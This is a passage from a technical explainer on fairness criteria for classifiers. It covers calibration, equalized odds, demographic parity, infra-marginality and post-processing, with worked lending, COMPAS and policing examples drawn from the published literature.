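These results show that a suitable selection exists, but not that anyone can find it in practice. The solver used everyone's actual outcome, whereas a real classifier has to use information available before the outcome is known. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that makes such a selection.

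A margin in percentage points is also easy to meet when the classifier selects few people. Suppose our lender has a PPV of 80% and the same TPR in both groups. By the identity, its FPR in group A is then four times its FPR in group B, whatever the TPR. At a TPR of 80%, the FPRs are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 points. At a TPR of 20%, they are 5% and 1.25%, and the lender passes with a gap of less than 4 points, although the ratio is the same. Bell and colleagues found that smaller selections make the three criteria easier to satisfy together. They attribute this to the higher PPV of a classifier that selects only the top-ranked people, but some of the effect must come from all the rates shrinking.

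### Calibration with one error rate

A developer who insists on calibration can still match one kind of error across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when this is possible and what it involves. They extend the two error rates to scores. The generalized FPR is the average score of people with negative outcomes, or y in the proof above. The generalized false negative rate is how far the average score of positives falls short of 1, or 1 − x. The line for a calibrated score then becomes

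generalized FPR = p/(1 − p) × generalized false negative rate

On a graph of the two rates, each group's calibrated scores lie on a line that runs from the origin, where prediction is perfect, to the point where everyone gets the base rate as their score. The lines for two groups meet only at the origin. If only one of the two rates, or a single weighted sum of them, has to match, many pairs of points meet the requirement. A calibrated score can therefore satisfy a version of equal opportunity in which positives have the same average score in both groups. If any second, different requirement of this kind is added, only perfect prediction meets both.

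To match one rate, Pleiss and colleagues start with the best calibrated score available for each group and make it worse for the group with the lower error rate. They do this by withholding information. With probability α, a person in that group gets the group's base rate instead of their own score. The scores stay calibrated because these people are a random sample of the group, so the share of them with a positive outcome is the base rate. The error rate rises in proportion to α, so the probability needed is

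α = (other group's rate − current rate) ÷ (constant score's rate − current rate)

Suppose the calibrated scores for our two groups have these averages.

| | Positives' average score | Negatives' average score | Generalized false negative rate | Generalized FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Group B | 60% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

To match the false negative rates, the developer must raise group A's from 30% to 40%. A constant score would give group A a false negative rate of 50%, so α is (40 − 30)/(50 − 30), or one half. The developer therefore gives a random half of group A a score of 50%, regardless of their records. This also raises group A's FPR from 30% to 40%, because when one error rate of a calibrated score gets worse, the other does too. Group B's FPR stays at 10%, so the gap in the FPR grows from 20 to 30 points.

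In this example, the developer cannot match the false positive rates without a better score for group A. Group B's rate would have to rise from 10% to 30%, but even giving everyone in group B the same score would raise it only to 20%.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors than withholding scores by lottery, provided the original scores cannot be improved. Each group's line contains only one point with the required rate. Another method could affect individuals in the group differently, but the group's error rates would be the same.

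The method was tested on three datasets. The first was a standard census dataset with 14 features, and the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Matching the generalized false negative rates of men and women was feasible, but it widened the gap between their false positive rates and increased the overall error.

The second dataset had records of 906 adults, and the task was to predict heart disease in middle-aged people and seniors. The two age groups were matched on a weighted sum of their error rates, in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. Matching made the predictions only slightly worse, because the groups' sums were almost equal to begin with. Equal sums can still come from different mixtures of errors, with more missed cases in one group and more false alarms in the other.

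When researchers tried to match the generalized FPR for Black and white defendants on the COMPAS data, no calibrated solution existed. The scores we made from the risk labels show why. Black defendants who were not rearrested have an average score of 48%. If every white defendant received their group's base rate instead of an individual score, the average for white defendants who were not rearrested would rise to only 39%.

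Pleiss and colleagues also adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds without requiring calibration. This approximately matched both error rates on all three datasets, but the scores were no longer calibrated. They suggest that in practice it may be best to choose either calibration or equalized odds rather than a weakened version of both.

### Calibrated scores and equal-error decisions

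The impossibility proofs require the same output to be calibrated and to have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the score to be calibrated and only the decisions made by applying one threshold to everyone's score to have equal error rates.

The four-cell table is enough to build an example in which each person's score is the share of positives among people in the same group with the same prediction.

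| | Score if marked positive | Score if marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% |
| Group B | 50% | 6% |

This score is calibrated within groups by construction. A lender that approves everyone with a score of 40% or more makes the same decisions as the original classifier, so its error rates are the same in both groups.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, because people who would repay have an average score of 68% in group A and 41% in group B. The PPVs are still 80% and 50%. Chouldechova pointed out that a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a given threshold, and this makes equal error rates possible.

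The example works for any threshold above 20% and up to 50%. At a threshold of 60%, the lender would approve nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a classifier can come from a calibrated score and a common threshold exactly when, in every group, the PPV is at least as high as the threshold and the share of positives among people marked negative is below it.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the decision-maker. A lender that considers a default k times as bad as a missed good borrower should approve people whose chance of repaying is at least k/(k + 1). If k is 10, the threshold is 91%. For a PPV that high in group B, the TPR would have to be 40 times the FPR. In our classifier it is only four times the FPR, so such a lender would need much better data. Reich and Vijaykumar argue that both criteria become easier to satisfy when an algorithm gets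 more information and harder when information is removed.

Their method first finds the error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss among those that meet the conditions. It then reassigns scores, partly at random, so that they stay calibrated and as close as possible to the originals. On the COMPAS data, with a threshold of 0.54, it removed the error-rate gaps between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated.

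They also simulated a lender with data from a US household survey. The task was to use more than 1,800 features to predict whether people would be able to pay for their housing and utilities two years later. The groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. The lender had a k of 10, and here the method had to equalize only the TPR.

| Scores | Lender's loss | TPR, more / less educated | FPR, more / less educated |
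|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| Calibrated with equal TPR, all features | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Most accurate, sensitive features left out | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Equalizing the TPR raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Also requiring calibration did not raise it further, since the loss with equal TPRs was 0.532 with or without a calibrated score. Leaving out the sensitive features, a common practice, was worse for the lender and for good borrowers in both groups.

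The reconciliation works at a threshold known in advance, but a lender with a different threshold may make unequal errors with the same scores. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version for thresholds known only roughly. It assigns no scores near the likely threshold, but it is feasible less often and its scores are less accurate. Both versions can also hide differences in risk within a group. In our example, everyone approved in group B has a score of 50%, although some of them are surely safer than others. A lender that could see more detailed scores would have a financial reason to use them, and the error rates might then become unequal again.

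### The conflict with demographic parity

When base rates differ, equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity, which requires equal shares of positive predictions. The share of a group that a classifier marks positive is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the shares differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

For our classifier this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between the 50% of group A and the 32% of group B that it marks positive. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and point out that a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is no better than a lottery, because people with positive outcomes are no more likely to be selected than anyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues noted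 the conflict in 2016 but overlooked this exception.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among the applicants, 33% of the 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of the 2,000 young workers would repay on time. The bank could use any of three classifiers.

| | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Share preselected, experienced / young |
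|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equalized odds | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| Equal TPR and demographic parity | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

The last row shows that a useful classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity, but its FPR is unequal across groups. Among applicants who would not repay on time, young ones are about two and a half times as likely to be preselected as experienced ones.

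The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for judging whether profiling discriminates indirectly. The framework compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population to see whether they match. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, show that this test is the same as demographic parity. When base rates differ, a public authority that passes the test must have unequal error rates, unless it selects people no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for differences in base rates before relying on the test. That may be difficult, because authorities often use demographic parity when they have no reliable record of outcomes.

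Small tolerances do not remove this conflict either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that TPR − FPR in either group can be no larger than

(gap in shares marked positive + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) ÷ difference in base rates

If our lender allowed each gap to be as large as 5 points, its TPR could exceed its FPR by at most 10/30, or about 33 points. The difference is 60 points for the classifier in the four-cell table.

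Calibration and demographic parity conflict even more directly. The average of a calibrated score equals the group's base rate, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The two groups therefore cannot have the same distribution of scores, even if prediction is perfect.

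## Why one threshold on a calibrated score gives unequal error rates

A lender can violate equalized odds just by treating everyone with the same score alike. Suppose its score is calibrated within groups and takes only two values, 0.6 and 0.2. The lender approves all applicants who score 0.6 and refuses all who score 0.2. Groups C and D have 1,000 people each and differ only in how many have each score.

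| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, approved | 500 people, of whom 300 would repay | 200 people, of whom 120 would repay |
| Score 0.2, refused | 500 people, of whom 100 would repay | 800 people, of whom 160 would repay |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| TPR | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% | 120 ÷ 280 = 42.9% |
| FPR | 200 ÷ 600 = 33.3% | 80 ÷ 720 = 11.1% |

A person who would repay has a 75% chance of getting a loan in group C and a 43% chance in group D, even though people with the same score get the same decision in either group. The gap arises because 160 of the 280 people in group D who would repay have a score of 0.2, compared with 100 of 400 in group C. Four times as many people with that score would default as would repay, and the lender cannot tell which are which, so it refuses them all.

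### How the risk distribution fixes the error rates

A group's risk distribution describes how many of its members have each probability of a positive outcome. In group C, half have a probability of 0.6 and half have 0.2. If the score is calibrated, the risk distribution and the threshold are all we need to calculate both rates. Let s be the share of the group at or above the threshold, m the average score of those people, and p the base rate. Then

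TPR = s × m ÷ p

FPR = s × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − p)

Because the score is calibrated, m equals the share of actual positives among the people above the threshold. In group C, s is 0.5, m is 0.6 and p is 0.4, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 33.3%.

Groups with different base rates always have different risk distributions, because the average of a calibrated score is the base rate. But groups with the same base rate can also have different distributions. Suppose everyone in a group E has a score of 0.4. Its base rate is 40%, as in group C, but the lender would approve nobody, so its TPR and FPR would both be 0%. A common threshold can therefore produce error-rate gaps even where the impossibility theorems do not apply.

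### Infra-marginality

Economists encountered this problem earlier, when testing human decision-makers for discrimination. Gary Becker had proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about each group turn out well. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank is probably holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Researchers later applied the test to the police. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

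Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which the outcome test fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They apply the same standard to everybody but find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and only 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test compares these two rates, so it would wrongly find discrimination against Black drivers.

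Whether officers use a double standard depends on how they treat drivers at the margin, close to the search threshold. The success rate of searches also depends on drivers far above it, whom any officer would search. Such people are infra-marginal, and a statistic's dependence on them is called infra-marginality.

The TPR and FPR have the same weakness. Suppose the 800 people with the lower score in group D had a 5% chance of repaying instead of 20%, and were scored accordingly. The lender would still refuse them, but group D would now contain only 160 people who would repay. Because 120 of those people get loans, the group's TPR would rise from 42.9% to 75%, the same as in group C. The lender would satisfy equal opportunity without changing any decisions, because people who were never close to approval had become less likely to repay.

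Comparing both search rates and the rates at which searches find contraband does not necessarily show which group faces the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which police search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and search 64% of another group and find it in 44%. The first group faces the lower threshold in one situation (30% against 35%), and the second group does in the other (25% against 30%). They therefore estimated thresholds and risk distributions together from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice too.

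Their estimates depend on assuming a particular family of curves for the risk distributions, as Gaebler and Goel (2025) point out in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler check that indicates discrimination only if two signs agree, for example if police search a group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. On 2.8 million police stops in California, the ordinary outcome test suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies. The new test instead found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities, so infra-marginality can hide discrimination as well as create a false appearance of it.

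### The case against comparing error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same criticism to algorithms. They think decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then hold everyone to the same threshold. This will normally produce error-rate gaps, which they think reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. A group may have a higher FPR because it faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or because it has a higher base rate. The PPV is infra-marginal as well, so their criticism applies to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as much as to ProPublica's attack on it.

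In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues used survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have the disease. If doctors follow a recommendation to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they will screen 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. This is a 12-point gap in the FPR, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Closing it would mean screening some people at low risk or leaving out some at higher risk.

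Screening is a favourable case for their argument, though. A false positive means that a healthy person has a blood test, and nobody loses a test because someone else gets one. In a bail decision, a false positive can mean jail. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but unequal rates of wrongful detention are harder to accept than unequal rates of blood tests.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for "almost every" set of risk distributions, applying the best single threshold to everyone gives unequal FPRs. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a set of distributions chosen at random has zero probability of being one. The theorem rules out only exact equality, which the slightest change in a distribution can break, so the gaps may be large or small.

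### Equal false positive rates from a worse score

Hardt and colleagues had argued that their criteria encourage developers to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel responded by showing that worse predictions can make the FPRs equal. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict new arrests for violent offences. In the data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had such an arrest. The model's AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The model therefore ranked people about equally well in both groups, but at a threshold of 25%, the FPR was much higher for Black defendants.

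They then gradually worsened the scores of Black defendants by pooling more and more low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving everyone in the pool its average risk. The scores stayed calibrated but moved towards the overall average of 21%, which is below the threshold, so fewer and fewer Black defendants exceeded it. The FPRs became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. By then, which Black defendants a court would still detain depended on luck rather than on who was riskiest.

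The lottery of Pleiss and colleagues has the same effect in group C. If a random two thirds of its members get the base rate of 0.4 in place of their own scores, the lender refuses all of them. The FPR falls from 33.3% to 11.1%, which matches group D. But the TPR also falls, from 75% to 25%, below group D's 42.9%. Withholding scores this way can never match both rates, because it shrinks both by the same factor. The TPR stays at 2.25 times the FPR in group C, while it is about 3.9 times the FPR in group D. The demonstration is therefore a strong objection to judging a score by its FPR alone, and a weaker one to equalized odds, which also requires equal TPRs.

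Worse information can also raise the FPR. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a model on imprecise measurements of Asian patients' age and body mass index. The estimated risks again moved towards the average, but here the average was far above the 1.5% threshold, so the share of Asian patients the model recommended for screening rose from 81% to 97%.

### Camp's theorem

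Camp worked out when an error-rate gap is certain and what its direction is. The first of his theorem's two assumptions is that people with the same score have positive outcomes equally often in both groups, and that this frequency rises with the score. Scores from 1 to 10, like those of COMPAS, can satisfy this assumption.

The second assumption is that the groups have a monotone likelihood ratio. The ratio at a given score is the share of one group with that score divided by the share of the other group with it. As the score rises, the ratio must either never fall or never rise. For groups C and D, the ratio is 50% ÷ 80% = 0.63 at the lower score and 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 at the higher one, so the assumption holds.

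If both assumptions hold and the base rates differ, we can deduce the direction of every gap for any threshold that leaves some people on each side.

| Measure | In the group with the higher base rate | Group C / group D |
|---|---|---|
| Share marked positive | Higher | 50% / 20% |
| TPR | Higher | 75% / 42.9% |
| FPR | Higher | 33.3% / 11.1% |
| PPV | Higher or equal | 60% / 60% |
| Share of those marked negative whose outcome is negative | Lower or equal | 80% / 80% |

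Because a given score corresponds to the same probability of a positive outcome in both groups, looking only at people with positive outcomes multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same number at every score. The ratio therefore still rises with the score, so positives in group C tend to have higher scores than positives in group D, and a larger share of them exceed any given threshold. The same is true of negatives.

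Camp also proves that the gaps have a minimum size. If "high" and "low" stand for the groups with the higher and lower base rates, at least one of these two statements must be true:

FNR(low) ÷ FNR(high) ≥ p(high) ÷ p(low)

FPR(high) ÷ FPR(low) ≥ (1 − p(low)) ÷ (1 − p(high))

Which error rate is certain to differ between the groups depends on where the threshold lies relative to the score at which the likelihood ratio passes 1. At every score below that point, the group with the lower base rate has a larger share of its members than the other group does. If the threshold is also below that point, this group has more missed positives but fewer positives per member, so its false negative rate must be higher by at least the ratio of the base rates. If the threshold is above that point, the same reasoning about negatives shows that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false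 positive rate. Similar bounds apply to the shares marked positive and negative, so a large difference in base rates rules out even approximate demographic parity.

Camp plotted the COMPAS scores and found that both assumptions roughly hold for Black and white defendants. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 at ProPublica's threshold, a score of 5, so both bounds should apply. In ProPublica's counts, the FNR of white defendants is 1.7 times that of Black defendants, above the minimum of 1.3, and the FPR of Black defendants is 1.9 times that of white defendants, above the minimum of 1.25. Given these base rates, any other score that met the assumptions would also have produced a substantial gap at any threshold. Camp warns against using the bounds to decide how large a gap to expect, or to excuse not checking how a model affects different groups.

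The second assumption fails when predictions are much more spread out in one group than in the other. According to Gaebler and Goel's supplement, two bell curves have a monotone likelihood ratio only if their standard deviations are equal. In the extreme case of groups C and E, everyone at 0.2 and 0.6 is in group C and everyone at 0.4 is in group E, so the ratio goes up and then down, and the error rates differ although the base rates are the same. The assumption also fails for the scores that reconciled calibration with equal-error decisions in the previous section. From lowest to highest, those scores were 6% (group B), 20% (group A), 50% (group B) and 80% (group A).

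Gaebler and Goel checked whether the assumption holds in data on loan defaults, COMPAS scores, police searches of pedestrians and law students' chances of passing the bar exam. In all four, the likelihood ratio generally rose or fell steadily with risk, with moderate exceptions. Their estimates are approximate, because they lacked some of the information the decision-makers had and knew about repayment only for people who had received loans.

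The first assumption can fail too, as it does when we compare COMPAS scores by sex. With base rates of 47% for men and 36% for women, the theorem would require an FNR at least 1.3 times as high for women or an FPR at least 1.2 times as high for men. The ratios in Downey's figures are only 1.06 and 1.01. The error rates can be this similar because COMPAS is miscalibrated by sex.

### What the designer chooses

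Designers partly shape the risk distributions said to explain the gaps in error rates, because a person's estimated risk depends on which features the model uses. Informative features move people's scores towards 0 and 1, while poor ones leave everyone near the average, though the base rate stays the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this but add that designers often have little room to change the distribution, since policy usually determines which outcome to predict and the available data limit the features.

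Their example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, shows how much harm a calibrated score can do. Suppose Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates. A score based on ZIP code alone is then calibrated. A bank can apply one threshold to everybody and still refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have shown them to be safe. The TPR for Black applicants would be very low. The groups' risk distributions completely explain the gap in TPR, but the bank produced those distributions by ignoring income and credit history.

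Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, argue that a small difference in risk between groups cannot justify a large gap in error rates. Suppose every defendant in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and every defendant in another has a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, a perfectly calibrated score gives an FPR of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. They would allow an FPR gap of at most λ times the difference in average risk between the groups' non-reoffenders, where λ depends on how the user weighs wrong decisions against unequal error rates. The gap in the 51% example is allowed only if λ is at least 50, while the gap between groups C and D is allowed if λ is at least 2.5. Choosing λ is a value judgement, as is deciding that any difference in risk justifies any gap. Better features would also help in the 51% example, since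 perfect prediction would remove the gap.

The error rates at a given threshold also depend on which outcome the score predicts, because changing the outcome changes both groups' risk distributions. In the COMPAS data, the base rate for Black defendants is 1.3 times that for white defendants when the outcome is any new arrest, but 1.75 times when it is a violent offence.

Applying one threshold to people's true risks would avoid the dependence on features, but nobody observes those risks. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, propose measuring how often a classifier departs from this ideal. They admit that the measure is only theoretical where the true probabilities are unknown, as when courts learn about reoffending only from the people they release. In their tests on real data, they used probabilities estimated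 from all the features in the dataset, so their benchmark still depended on which features the dataset included.

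## Adjusting a classifier to meet the criteria

An organisation can correct a classifier that violates equalized odds by changing some of its predictions, without building a new classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed this technique, which is called post-processing. To work out which predictions to change, the organisation needs a sample of people whose prediction, group and outcome it knows. After that, it needs only each new person's prediction and group. A court could therefore correct a score like COMPAS without knowing how Northpointe calculates it.

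### Correcting yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a lender's classifier has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80% in group E, but an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 60% in group F. The groups are equally large, half the applicants in each would repay, and the lender considers false positives and false negatives equally bad.

The lender can correct the predictions in each group with two probabilities. Let k be the probability of keeping a positive prediction and r the probability of turning a negative prediction into a positive one. The group's new rates are then

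new FPR = k × FPR + r × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + r × (1 − TPR)

We can plot these rates as a point on the axes of a ROC curve, with the FPR first. If k is 1 and r is 0, the lender follows the classifier, and group E stays at (20%, 80%). If both are 0, the lender refuses everyone, which gives (0%, 0%). If both are 1, it approves everyone, which gives (100%, 100%). If k is 0 and r is 1, the lender does the opposite of what the classifier predicts, which gives (80%, 20%). Any other choice of k and r is a mixture of these four policies, so the lender can move group E to any point in the four-sided figure with these corners, but only to those points. The figure for group F has corners at (0%, 0%), (10%, 60%), (90%, 40%) and (100%, 100%).

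Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both figures. Equal opportunity only requires the two points to be at the same height. The lender then chooses the permitted solution with the lowest expected loss. The rates and the loss are linear in the four unknowns (k and r for each group), so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

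With two groups, we can also solve the problem by hand. The best common point is the upper left corner of the area where the figures overlap. This corner is where the line from (0%, 0%) to group E's own point crosses the line from group F's own point to (100%, 100%). The TPR is four times the FPR on the first line, and the two lines cross at an FPR of 15.6% and a TPR of 62.5%. To reach this point, the lender keeps each positive prediction in group E with probability 25/32 and changes each negative prediction in group F to positive with probability 1/16.

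If each group has 3,200 people, the expected counts are whole numbers.

| | Group E, before → after | Group F, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 1,280 → 1,000 | 960 → 1,000 |
| Good borrowers refused | 320 → 600 | 640 → 600 |
| Future defaulters approved | 320 → 250 | 160 → 250 |
| Future defaulters refused | 1,280 → 1,350 | 1,440 → 1,350 |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% → 26.6% | 25% → 26.6% |

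The lender makes more mistakes in both groups. In group F, 40 more good borrowers get loans, but so do 90 more people who will default. In group E, 280 good borrowers lose their loans by lottery, however strong their applications were.

For equal opportunity, the best common TPR is 60%. Group F already has that rate, so its predictions don't change. The lender keeps three quarters of the positive predictions in group E, which gives the group an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 60%. Group E's error rises to 27.5%, even higher than under equalized odds. The overall error is 26.3% for equal opportunity and 26.6% for equalized odds, compared with 22.5% before any correction.

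The solution also depends on how bad each type of error is. If a default were five times as bad as a missed good borrower, the best solution under equalized odds would be to refuse everyone. The lender would then lose its loans in group F, even though they would still be worth making, because six approved borrowers there repay for each one who defaults.

### Thresholds for scores

A lender that has scores can do better than cancel approvals at random, because it can refuse the applicants with the lowest scores first. Each group has its own ROC curve, and the lender chooses a point on each curve by setting a threshold for that group. If the curves are continuous, every TPR corresponds to some threshold in each group, so the lender can achieve equal opportunity without randomizing any decisions by picking a target TPR and applying the two thresholds that produce it. If a curve dips below the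 straight line between two of its points, randomly choosing between the two corresponding thresholds could still give a lower FPR at the same TPR. Hardt and colleagues show that the expected loss of the best solution is a convex function of the target TPR, so any local minimum is also the global minimum and a simple search can find it.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because both rates have to match, and one fixed threshold per group can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet. They may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a randomized threshold. Suppose that in one group a threshold of 650 gives an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 50%, while a threshold of 600 gives 30% and 80%. To reach 20% and 65%, which may lie below the curve, the lender approves everyone above 650, refuses everyone below 600 and tosses a coin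 for those in between. Randomizing between two thresholds is enough to reach any point between the curve and the diagonal.

All groups can reach a point only if it lies under every group's ROC curve, after any dents in the curves are replaced with straight lines. At each FPR, the group with the lowest curve therefore determines the highest TPR that all groups can share. Hardt and colleagues argue from this that equalized odds gives developers a reason to improve predictions for the group they predict worst.

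### When a correction afterwards is good enough

Post-processing uses only the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that this is enough to match the error rates of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, even one that uses all the features, if the score is each person's true probability of a positive outcome given their features and group. To see why, suppose that such a classifier decides about each person using the features of somebody else, drawn at random from people with the same group and the same probability. The decisions then depend only on the probability and the group. Individuals may get different decisions, but the error rates don't change, because the probability already contains all the information in the features about the outcome.

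Real scores only approximate these probabilities, but a good approximation adds little error. If the real score's TPR and FPR are within one percentage point of the ideal score's at every threshold in each group, the corrected classifier's error is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier satisfying equalized odds.

The guarantee fails for yes-or-no predictions. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which the group and one other feature, X, both predict the outcome well, but the group predicts it slightly better. Suppose the group, coded 1 or 0, matches the outcome 90% of the time, X matches it 80% of the time, and the two are independent among people with the same outcome. The chances of a positive outcome are then as follows.

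| | X = 1 | X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

The most accurate classifier marks everyone in group 1 positive and everyone in group 0 negative, and is wrong 10% of the time. Its predictions don't depend on X and are identical within each group. An adjustment that uses only these predictions and the group can therefore equalize the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a positive prediction, which raises the error to 50%. A classifier that used X as its prediction would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 20%.

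If the lender had kept the probabilities, it could have used a threshold of 80% in group 1 and 20% in group 0, which gives the same decisions as following X. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a score doesn't always help, because a model restricted to few features may use group alone, so that its score doesn't depend on X. They conclude that developers should impose the constraint during training and then use fresh data to correct the remaining gap.

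### Imposing the constraint during training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which errors on some people count more than errors on others. The developer first writes equalized odds as a list of limits. For each group and outcome, the share of people marked positive must be within a chosen tolerance of the share among everyone with that outcome. With two groups and two outcomes, this makes four comparisons, each with an upper and a lower limit.

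Every limit then gets a price, which the classifier has to pay for exceeding it. The method works like a game between two players. One chooses a classifier to make the error plus the payments as small as possible, and the other sets the prices to make the same sum as large as possible. They play in rounds:

1. All prices start equal, so the payments cancel out and the first classifier is the one that ordinary training would produce.
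2. The algorithm measures how far this classifier exceeds each limit and raises the prices of the limits it exceeds relative to the others.
3. It converts the prices into a weight for each training example and trains a new classifier on the weighted data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing the average of their choices so far.

The conversion in step 3 lets the developer use existing training software. Suppose the TPR is too low in group F, and that groups E and F are equally large with the same base rate. Missing a good borrower normally carries a penalty of 1. The algorithm might raise this penalty to 1.2 in group F and lower it to 0.8 in group E, so that training the next classifier puts more weight on finding the good borrowers in group F. If an adjustment is larger than 1, the algorithm reverses the label, and trains the classifier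 to approve somebody who defaulted.

The procedure produces one classifier per round, and the lender picks one of them at random for each decision. If the training software finds the best classifier for each set of weights, the error averaged over these random choices is close to the lowest that any mixture of classifiers of the chosen type can achieve within the limits. The limits may not hold exactly on new data.

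A developer who wants to avoid a randomized classifier can try a grid of weights on the fairness constraints and keep the single best classifier. *FIFA* (2022) recommends this for large models, since the randomized version has to store every intermediate model. But the grid grows quickly with the number of groups. For equalized odds, it has two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

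In tests on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and Dutch occupations, post-processing left no measurable gaps, but its error was sometimes higher than that of the randomized version of the new method with equally small gaps. The new method also lets the developer choose any intermediate gap.

### Comparisons of the methods

Many researchers have concluded from such results that post-processing is the inferior option. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a model trained for accuracy and fairness together can find the best balance between them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that most of the comparisons behind this view were unfair in two ways. (Hardt is one of the inventors of post-processing.)

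Comparisons can mislead because researchers usually make post-processing close the gap completely, while competing methods leave some of it. In our example with groups E and F, the error was 26.6% with no gap. If the lender allows each rate to differ by up to 5 points, the best correction has an error of 25.4%. A competing method with that error and those gaps would look more accurate than the exact correction, though it would be no better than post-processing with the same tolerance. Cruz and Hardt therefore extend the linear program to allow a tolerance, which can also remove the need for a lottery because each group can stay on its own ROC curve.

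The other problem is that the methods often start from models of different quality. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained under a constraint and, ignoring the constraint, choose the threshold for each group that makes the model most accurate. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the model's underlying scores are, so they can be compared with those of an ordinary model.

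Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models for 11 evaluations on six datasets, mostly US census data with up to 2.3 million people. On each census task they tried 20 combinations of methods, including the two versions of the reductions approach, with 50 different settings each. They then chose the model with the most accurate unprocessed scores, ignoring fairness, and post-processed it to every level of tolerance. At every level, it matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. It also took much less computing time, since the randomized reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model of the same type.

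On three of the five main census tasks, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt take this to mean that such a method can help by producing better scores, perhaps because it uses more computing power, and that post-processing can then use those scores. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not seem to arise in these data, probably because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities. That is less certain for small datasets, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

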